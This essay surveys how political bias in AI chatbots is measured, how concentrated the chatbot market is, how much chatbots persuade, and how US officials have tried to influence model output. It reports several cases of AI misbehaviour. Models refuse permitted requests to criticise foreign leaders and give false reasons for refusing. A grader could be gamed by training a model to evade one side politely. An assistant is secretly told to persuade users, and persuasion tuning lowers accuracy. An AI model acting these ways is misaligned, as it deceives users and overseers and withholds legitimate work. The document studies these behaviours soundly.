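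Results this consistent are hard to dismiss, but it isn't clear what they show about ordinary conversations. The quizzes were written for people. A person who strongly agrees that the rich pay too little tax will probably argue that way in conversation, but a model that picks the same option when forced to choose may set out both sides at length when someone asks it about tax. The forced choice rules out that kind of answer, which is the kind OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to give.

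The average can also mislead, because a model that is far left on guns and far right on taxes scores as centrist, just like one that is moderate on everything. Where the centre falls also depends on how the quiz was designed. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) accepts that the quizzes may be badly calibrated and that their fixed options don't resemble real use. It therefore combines four methods, one of which compares a model's language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

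### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test checks for political bias without having to find the political centre. The tester writes two requests that differ only in their politics, gives each to the model in a fresh conversation, and compares the two answers, counting any difference in treatment as bias.

Suppose a tester asks for a short speech defending each party's position on five topics, and a grader marks every speech out of ten.

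| Topic | Speech for the Democratic position | Speech for the Republican position |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 8 | 8 |
| Guns | 9 | 6 |
| Immigration | 7 | 8 |
| Tariffs | 5 | 8 |
| Policing | 8 | Refused |

On the four topics with two speeches, the Republican speeches average 7.5 and the Democratic ones 7.25, so the model looks almost perfectly balanced. If the tester counts the refusal as a zero, the model favours the Democrats by 1.4 points. If the tester counts the pairs whose scores are within a point of each other, only abortion and immigration pass, and the model scores 40 percent for even-handedness. That percentage would be the same if every failure had hurt the same party.

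The tester also has to find requests that mirror each other. "Argue for a ban on assault weapons" and "argue against a ban on assault weapons" are a fair pair. "Argue that the 2020 election was fair" and "argue that the 2020 election was stolen" are political opposites, but they are not a fair pair because only the first claim is true.

### What the companies' own tests found

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the prompts in each pair taking opposing positions. The tasks ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A pair got a low score if, for example, the model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored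 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

Anthropic also measured how often models mentioned the opposing view. Llama 4 did so in 31 percent of its answers and Grok 4 in 34 percent, although their even-handedness scores were 30 points apart. A model can therefore mention opposing views quite often and still give one side worse answers.

The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which tells the model to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change these scores, so this difference may explain part of GPT-5's lower score, though Gemini did well without one.

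In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 percent for its three Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) could not find how many prompt pairs the company had used or which model had graded them. If the company again used 1,350 pairs, about 14 failed, and a regulator would care a lot whether 7 or all 14 disadvantaged Republicans.

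The Stochastic Parrot, a website that describes itself as machine-run, also tried 36 pairs of its own. Two graders from outside Anthropic passed the two Claude models it tested on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as low as 82 percent. The site found clearer signs of uneven treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which refused the Republican version of one email request 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once. If Luna treated the two versions alike, chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in fifty. But this was one request, and a site that runs many such checks can find some gaps like this by chance.

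OpenAI's test works differently. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

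The answer then gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent better than their predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. Neutral questions produced little bias and angry ones produced moderate bias. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones.

That asymmetry might come from the models or from the questions. One liberal question used the word "racist" for border policy, and its conservative counterpart referred to an invasion. Nobody can be sure such questions are equally angry in tone. The scores also have no obvious pass mark, since even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

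OpenAI's best-known figure is that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 5.75 percent of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's users were similar, 0.01 percent of all responses would be about one in 575 political responses, or about one in 50 election responses if all the biased ones were about elections. This calculation is rough because the products differ and Anthropic counted conversations where OpenAI counted responses. A company with a legal duty to report bias would have a strong incentive to choose the largest denominator.

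### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models, removed the models' names, and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans in head-to-head comparisons. The comparisons produced 180,126 ratings, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. They saw Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

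The study's great strength is that people in both parties saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, distrust of Silicon Valley could explain it. The perceived slant also varied by question. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, so at least some of it seems easy to remove.

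Perceived slant is still different from actual slant. If most people believe crime is rising when it is falling, an accurate answer will look biased to them. A company that trained its model to satisfy the raters might get a model that tells people what they already think. Rozado and Philip Tetlock's point that raters pass on the norms of their own time also applies here, so a panel in 2036 might put the political middle somewhere else.

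### Whether an AI can do the grading

Hiring ten thousand raters is expensive, so most large tests use a model as the grader. The tester writes instructions defining each fault, gives them to the grader along with the answers, and collects the scores. The tester then checks a sample of the scores against those from other graders or people.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. But models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that their grades are fair. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified far-left content 19.2 percent of the time and far-right content only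 2 percent of the time.

Evidence from a study of television news is more favourable. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeated its analysis with four other models, from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, whose reported politics differ. All four matched human labels about as well as the original grader, and all the main findings held. However, the models placed the news at different points on the political scale.

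These results can be reconciled because AI graders seem fairly good at detecting which of two texts is more partisan but much worse at judging where the middle is. Similarly, two thermometers can both show that Tuesday was warmer than Monday even if one reads three degrees too high. AI graders therefore seem accurate enough to compare models or track one over time, but not to support a fine, which needs a fixed line between balanced and unbalanced answers. Paired prompts reduce the problem because the grader compares two answers with each other, though a grader that tends to rate conservative arguments as less convincing could still score the conservative answer lower.

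The grader's instructions also matter. As graders, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A company could exploit a grader like that by training its model to politely evade one side's requests.

### Refusals to criticise governments

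A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still have a political slant that no test of US parties would detect. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of whether models would criticise governments around the world. The Associated Press article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the leader of China or the king of Thailand.

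The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares how often AI models refuse to write criticism of the authorities in five places that punish it (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026, researchers asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about four leaders or institutions in each place, repeating every request five times. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the places that punish criticism and 14 percent of requests about the others.

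The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where criticising Xi Jinping is legal. Some models explained their refusals by citing rules they didn't follow. A Claude model declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president and wrote that it would decline for any political figure, "regardless of country". The same model made a flyer against Trump all five times the researchers asked.

The Oversight Board could not tell whether the companies intended any of this. The models may have picked up the caution from their training text, or learned in post-training to avoid putting people at risk. A flyer against the king of Thailand can put a protester in prison, so a model's refusal to write one might not reflect bias in the king's favor. The models also refused more requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, than about one of the five restrictive places.

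In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts this documented problem with the FTC's more speculative concern that companies secretly train models to distort facts. The Board asked all its questions in English, so it probably missed part of the problem. PBS describes a separate study in which American academics found that governments can influence US-built models through the non-English text the models learn from.

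The Board's study also shows that refusals are much easier to classify than quality. Its reviewers almost always agreed on whether a model had refused, and its automated grader matched them 97 percent of the time. But the Board had to make one debatable choice about what to count as a refusal. When a researcher demanded a yes or no on whether to support a government and the model gave both sides equally, the Board counted that as a refusal, whereas Anthropic would count much the same answer as good behaviour.

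### Whether models follow their specifications

OpenAI's bias test also checks whether its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI staff wrote sample answers that met the Spec's standard of objectivity and used them to design the grading instructions. By that measure, the models followed the Spec closely on neutral questions and less closely on angry ones. Their most common failures were presenting opinions as their own, covering one side more fully, and matching an angry user's tone.

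That evidence dates from 2025, and an OpenAI model did the grading. The test counted personal political opinions as a fault, but the Spec has since changed, and its October 2026 version lets a model take a side when the user asks. Unless OpenAI has updated its grading instructions, a model could lose marks for doing what the current Spec allows. Anyone enforcing a company's own document would have to revise the test whenever the company revised the document.

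The Oversight Board's results provide an outside check on a few of AI developers' stated aims. Its researchers found that Claude models tended to decline yes-or-no verdicts on governments and offer facts or several perspectives instead, which is roughly what Anthropic wants. Grok 4 Fast almost never declined to give an opinion, which fits xAI's stated aim of maximising users' control.

Claude's refusals to write the flyers fit Anthropic's aims less well. The company wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and opposition to Xi Jinping is surely one of them. Still, the refusals don't clearly breach Anthropic's policy. The Board tested Claude through paid developer access, with a one-line system prompt, while Anthropic sets its political standards for its own platforms and lets developers depart from them. A fair test of whether Anthropic follows its policy would have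 to use those platforms, with the system prompt the public gets.

### What a law could rest on

A duty of equal willingness is the easiest to measure. A law could forbid a company's model to refuse one party's requests noticeably more often than the matching requests from the other. Officials wouldn't have to judge the quality of any speech or essay. A regulator would need roughly 430 requests from each side to distinguish reliably between a refusal rate of 5 percent and one of 10 percent, which is cheap. The choice of requests would be the main opening for partisanship. One way to limit it would be to let each party write half of them and throw out any pair that the other party didn't accept as a fair match. The company could still comply by refusing everybody, so the regulator would have to publish the total refusal rate as well. (The objection about compelled speech would remain, however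 well officials can count refusals.)

For now, equal quality seems suitable only for disclosure. If human graders disagree about roughly one pair in seven, a company that scored 90 percent could plausibly blame the graders for the whole shortfall. A law could instead require companies to publish their test pairs, the grader and its instructions, and which side each failure hurt, so that outsiders could rerun the test behind a score like Anthropic's 99 percent. Ratings by Democrats and Republicans should also be used only for disclosure, because a company shouldn't face a penalty when the public dislikes an accurate answer. Questionnaires are too far from normal use for it to be worth requiring companies to disclose their scores.

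Stated opinions are fairly easy to detect, but a law against them would resemble the FCC's 1941 ban on editorials, and the Supreme Court struck down a similar ban for public stations in 1984. Accuracy can be checked where a question has a settled answer, such as the date of an election. Anthropic has tested a step towards this, reporting in 2026 that two Claude models searched the web for current information on 92 and 95 percent of questions about the midterms. But if officials graded the accuracy of answers about whether tariffs help workers, they would be settling the political argument themselves.

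The case for a duty of equal quality would be stronger if graders chosen separately by the two parties gave similar scores on pairs the company had never seen. The graders would have to agree on which answers pass, not just on which model is better. Researchers would also need to test longer conversations and models that know something about the user, since Anthropic's evaluation covers one reply to one short request and OpenAI's leaves out web search.

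Regulators would also have to repeat the tests often. Fortune (2025) reports that during the 2024 campaign, Sarah Cen and colleagues put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected over 16 million answers. A regulator would need a similar record to know whether a failed test reflected a lasting slant or a temporary one.

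## How concentrated conversational AI is and how far it changes opinions

A slanted chatbot does little harm if few people use it, or if its answers don't change anyone's mind. People who want to impose common carrier or balance duties on AI companies usually assume that a few companies reach most of the public and can shift its opinions. The audience is concentrated, though how concentrated depends on what analysts count. Chatbots can persuade people in experiments, but they seem to persuade them much less in everyday use.

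### What the usage figures count

OpenAI said in November 2026 that about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Google said in August that Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), which collects these figures, notes that the companies report different statistics. Google's monthly count includes people who use Gemini only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss.

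Analytics firms' estimates of market share differ. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT received 56.6 percent of October's visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7 percent and Claude 11.7 percent, based on Similarweb's estimates of website visits. Sensor Tower estimates monthly users instead. Its shares for May were 46.4, 27.7 and 10.3 percent, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). Those shares appear to count a person once for each chatbot they use.

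A third estimate, from the marketing agency Graphite, counts both app sessions and website visits. On that measure, ChatGPT accounted for more than 81 percent of activity across six chatbots in September, and no rival reached 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

Phone use accounts for much of the gap. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, with data up to December 2025, puts 83 percent of AI use worldwide in mobile apps, which website figures exclude. But a website visit lasts until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, while an app session covers only the time the app is in use. Six quick looks at the ChatGPT app in half an hour could therefore count as six sessions, while six looks at its website could count as one visit. User counts are better for judging how many people a company reaches, and session counts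 are better for judging how much those people rely on it.

Message counts would be the closest measure of who answers the public's questions, but companies rarely publish them. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in October 2025. A year later, only about one in five consumer messages sought information, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026).

### A comparison with the three networks

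Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. For October's website visits, the three leading chatbots contribute 3,204 + 610 + 137 = 3,951. The other four share the remaining 7 percent and add at most 49, so the index is just under 4,000.

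| What the figure counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030 to 3,100 |
| Website visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,960 to 4,000 |
| Website visits and app sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | About 6,700 |

If ABC, CBS and NBC had each held a third of the television audience, the index would have been 3,333. Other stations took some viewers, so the true figure was probably lower. Measured by users, conversational AI is therefore about as concentrated as network television was. It is somewhat more concentrated by website visits and about twice as concentrated by sessions. All three AI figures are far above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines.

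The index also depends on what counts as the market. Adding search engines mostly adds Google. Graphite estimated that in late 2025 Google had 71 percent of search-like activity, including Gemini, and ChatGPT had 20 percent. Those two shares alone give an index of 5,441. The estimate was shaky, though. Southern (2026) reports in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that the updated study dropped the comparison as unreliable. A market that included newspapers and television would look far less concentrated, but nobody has a common unit for comparing newspaper articles with chatbot answers.

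Concentration among chatbots has been falling. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of website visits at 76 percent in June 2025 and 53 percent in May 2026. ChatGPT's share alone would have put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, at 5,776 or more in June 2025.

### How easily users can leave

That fall suggests that ChatGPT cannot keep rivals out. Visits to its website stayed roughly flat while the rest of the market grew, so the fall doesn't show that its users are leaving. Gemini took most of the share ChatGPT lost.

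New services are also fairly easy to build. For an experiment on persuasion, three political scientists made their own assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and more than 3,000 people used it for months. It ran on Claude and on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download and run its models. A publisher or political group that dislikes ChatGPT's answers could build a similar assistant without training its own model.

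Most people still use only one AI service. The venture capital firm a16z reports that for most of 2025 fewer than 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider, and that only 9 percent of consumers paid for more than one AI subscription. In newer figures from the marketing agency Salience, ChatGPT has 494 million users, Gemini 310 million and Claude 86 million, but only 29 million people use all three. That is about 6 percent of ChatGPT's users and a third of Claude's, so ChatGPT's users are the least likely to compare its answers with those of the other two.

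Memory is a plausible source of lock-in, since a chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and writing style is harder to give up, but the evidence is thin. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of new Claude users who were still using it after six months rose from 25 to 45 percent. Memory or a better product could have caused that increase. Memory is also partly portable. The political scientists asked people who already used AI to have their usual chatbot write a handoff document about their preferences, which the new assistant then used.

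Default placement seems to be a stronger advantage. Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and the research group Epoch AI thinks this probably explains Meta's claim of a billion monthly users. Google has put AI into its search engine, and its AI Overviews now appear in nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Similarweb found that AI Overviews kept spreading while use of Google's AI Mode, which people have to choose, levelled off.

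Market shares also leave out the products that other businesses build on a few developers' models. According to Rijo, Anthropic gets about 45 percent of its revenue from selling such businesses access to its models. Someone may think they are comparing two independent services when both use Claude to write their answers.

### Models told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that had been told which side to argue, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

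The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by nearly 12 points on the agreement scale. A 12-point shift doesn't mean that 12 percent of people changed sides. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

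The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to supply plenty of information moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that remember their users.

A model's persuasiveness depended more on how its developer adapted it than on its size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, while the researchers estimated that ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points. They also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older GPT-4o, by having a second model pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. A company therefore doesn't need a large market share or a large budget to have a persuasive chatbot.

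Some of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checks. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 16 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start, and nearly 30 percent of the claims models made under it were inaccurate. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason people changed their minds.

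Other experiments support this. Lin and colleagues' 2025 study in *Nature*, on AI dialogues with voters, also used chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade. A follow-up by Hackenburg and others, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a chatbot that was arguing a case. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla used an assistant they had built to test what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. After 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota had used the assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers divided them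 into three groups.

One group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion of the scheme by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the one open argument moved it by 0.49. In a ballot on the scheme, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open argument would have shifted it by 21 points.

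The main obstacle was that people seldom gave the assistant a chance to raise these issues. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent. The mentions were also weak. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded.

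Velez and colleagues think a company would also lose customers if its assistant used hidden persuasion. Users in the hidden persuasion group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. The researchers paid everyone to hold ten conversations a week, so the experiment couldn't show whether real customers would leave.

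A determined company could plausibly change opinions more, because the researchers changed only the system prompt, told the assistant to be discreet and did not use post-training, which Hackenburg and colleagues found very effective. But the researchers also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

A side test in the same study is more relevant to a duty of balance. Participants discussed social media with the assistant, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced account of its benefits and harms. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open argument over basic income. Three weeks later, 0.10 standard deviations of that effect remained. One-sided answers can therefore have a lasting effect when a subject comes up, although the researchers had paid these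 participants to raise it.

Both studies compare people who talked to a deliberately persuasive model with people who didn't, so neither measures how an ordinary chatbot's unintended slant affects its users. The leftward slant that both Democrats and Republicans saw in most models might have shifted opinion a little over several years, or not at all.

### Bottlenecks and market power

ChatGPT's share of sessions, however large, doesn't give OpenAI the physical control over other speakers that the Supreme Court relied on in the cable case. About 95 percent of ChatGPT's users also use Google. A court would probably treat people who never try a second chatbot like loyal readers of one newspaper.

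AI Overviews come closer to a bottleneck. Google decides whether its own summary appears above other publishers' links, and it competes with many of those publishers for advertising. The Next Web reports that news was the only major category of website to lose traffic over the past year, falling 5 percent while chatbots grew 57 percent. For cable, the Court wanted evidence of harm to other speakers, but these figures don't show that the summaries caused the fall, and the links are still on the page. Better evidence would compare the same sites' traffic from searches with and without a summary. If that comparison showed harm, it would support a duty to display other people's work, but a duty to write balanced answers would go much further.

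Most of the other evidence fits competition law better. A high concentration index, memories that users can't easily move and a few developers behind many products all suggest that a company might be able to treat its customers worse without losing them. An antitrust agency can investigate that without deciding whether a chatbot's answer about tariffs was fair. Zhang, who would leave most chatbot bias to the market, also supports measures against concentration in the AI industry, because the market can correct bias only if companies compete.

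The persuasion experiments fit neither approach well, because the First Amendment protects speech whether or not it is persuasive, and being persuasive isn't an antitrust offence. The experiments would matter mainly if a government had to prove that slanted answers do serious harm. Velez and colleagues' results would make that hard to prove, though they warn that even small effects could matter in a close election. If a third of voters used one chatbot and it changed one in a hundred of their votes, it would change about 0.3 percent of all votes. That could decide a very close race, yet a company with a third of the audience might not count as dominant under a law written for monopolies.

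## How US officials have tried to influence what models say

Since July 2025, without waiting for proof that slanted chatbots change votes, US officials have tried to influence AI companies through federal contracts, consumer-protection law, investigations and a national security designation. Congress has given no agency general authority over the political content of chatbots' answers, so officials have used powers meant for other purposes, much as Brendan Carr did with ABC's licences.

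### What the government demands as a buyer

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. It also criticises critical race theory, the idea of systemic racism, and an image generator that changed the race of popes and Vikings, but it gives no example of a conservative dogma.

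The order is milder than its title suggests. A developer may build a partisan judgement into a model if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it. A vendor can meet the second condition by disclosing the model's system prompt, behaviour specification or test results. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to agencies on carrying out the order. Agencies must obtain basic documents from each vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They must also give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, such as results from political bias tests, but the guidance sets no standard test or passing score.

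In June 2026 the government proposed standard language for federal contracts. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes the clause, which would require contractors to ensure that a model "is developed and monitored" according to the principles. It would also bar them from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgements in the model's output. The ban omits the order's exception for judgements that the user requests or can see. Read literally, it would rule out a built-in viewpoint even if the developer had disclosed it publicly.

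The government has more freedom when it buys AI models than when it regulates them, because an agency choosing software for its own staff is deciding how to do its own work. If the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a model to draft letters to veterans, it can require the letters to follow its policies. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and keep selling its chatbot to everyone else. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose nearly everything else the administration has done in this area, but even they accept that its order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

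In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use grants to stop public broadcasters from editorialising. In 2013 it struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could choose which work to pay for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside that work.

The word "developed" in the proposed clause could bring federal contracts close to that limit. A vendor could satisfy a rule about output by giving the government's version its own system prompt and leaving the public's version unchanged. A rule about development seems to cover post-training, and training a separate model for the government costs far more than writing a separate prompt. A company might well train one model to the government's standard and sell it to everybody. The purchasing rule would then shape the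 answers the public gets, although no law required it. A court would have to decide whether the government was setting a condition on the product it was buying or trying to control the company's other speech.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Trump moved from government purchasing to regulation with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Commissioners voted 2-0 to publish it as a proposal. Trump had removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners the year before.

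The legal basis is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A company violates it if what it says, omits or does is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's choices.

The FTC finds the claim in the companies' marketing. Anthropic has advertised Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC reads these phrases as a promise that the systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It argues that consumers believe this promise, citing a figure that more than 90 percent of the time they accept an answer without checking it.

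Under the FTC's theory, a company deceives users about what kind of product it sells when it secretly trains its model to aim at something other than accuracy. The FTC's example is a developer who has the model correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Such a model might add two women to the list when a user asks who signed the Declaration of Independence, because its developer wanted more women in the story. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* stresses that the proposal covers deliberate design choices and not "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce by accident.

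A company could avoid liability by telling users that its model puts other aims ahead of what they ask for. The notice would have to be prominent, and more prominent the further the model departs from what people expect. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. xAI sued over it in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a court suspended enforcement. Colorado then replaced the law with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC thinks the new version has many of the same problems. It argues that a developer might make its system less accurate to avoid unequal results between groups, and then hide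 the change from customers. The FTC reasons that because no state can require a company to deceive people, federal law overrides Colorado's where the two conflict.

The FTC's own remedy, a prominent notice, weakens that argument. If a notice cures the deception, a company can comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC by publishing one, an approach Steptoe describes. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law stands in the way of what Congress wanted from Section 5, but this is harder to prove than a direct conflict, and no court has accepted it.

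### The strongest version of the FTC's case

Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, defends part of the proposal in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He writes that people who rely on AI for important decisions "deserve to know" when its designers gave it aims materially different from what users would reasonably expect. But he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual method of analysis.

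The sympathetic half of that comment is sometimes right. If a chatbot recommends a mattress because the manufacturer paid it to, the user has no way of knowing. Szóka and colleagues, who want the FTC to drop its theory, agree that such hidden advertising may be deceptive. The FTC could reasonably ask why a hidden political aim should be more acceptable than a hidden commercial one. Competition won't reliably expose a hidden aim, because most people use only one AI service and a slanted answer can look complete.

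In some cases the FTC could also prove deception without judging any political answer. OpenAI has promised not to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. If investigators found a system message that told ChatGPT to make one party's candidates look better, they could compare it with that promise without deciding what a fair account of the candidates would be. But this case depends on a specific promise and a document that contradicts it. The FTC proposes to infer a general promise of accuracy from marketing and apply it to everything a model writes.

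### Fox News, encyclopedias and other objections

In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman, refused, saying he knew of no case in which the agency had investigated a news organisation's slogan, and that it could not assess the petition "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC has the same problem with the terms "truth-seeking" and "accurate". To decide whether Claude's answers on a disputed subject matched its advertising, officials would first have to decide which view of the subject was correct.

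They add that publishers have made much bigger promises than AI companies do. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy and fairness without political or religious bias "of any kind". The FTC brought cases against encyclopedia publishers, but over their sales methods. In 2020, when Republican politicians wanted action against social media companies, another Republican chairman, Joe Simons, replied that the agency's authority covered commercial speech, not "political content curation".

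The FTC can sometimes challenge claims about what is in a publication. In a case about a diabetes guide, a federal court let the FTC challenge advertisements that said the guide's method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, when part of it was entirely about diet. The FTC could also challenge advertisements that called the method scientifically proven, since nobody had tested it. But the court would not let the FTC litigate the guide's medical theories.

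Szóka and colleagues argue that the AI companies' promises are more like "Fair and Balanced" than like the diabetes advertisements, because nobody can measure them. That is true of the slogans the FTC quotes, but less true of the bias scores that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. If a company invented such a score and used it to sell its product, the FTC could prove this from the company's test records without having to decide how a chatbot ought to discuss abortion.

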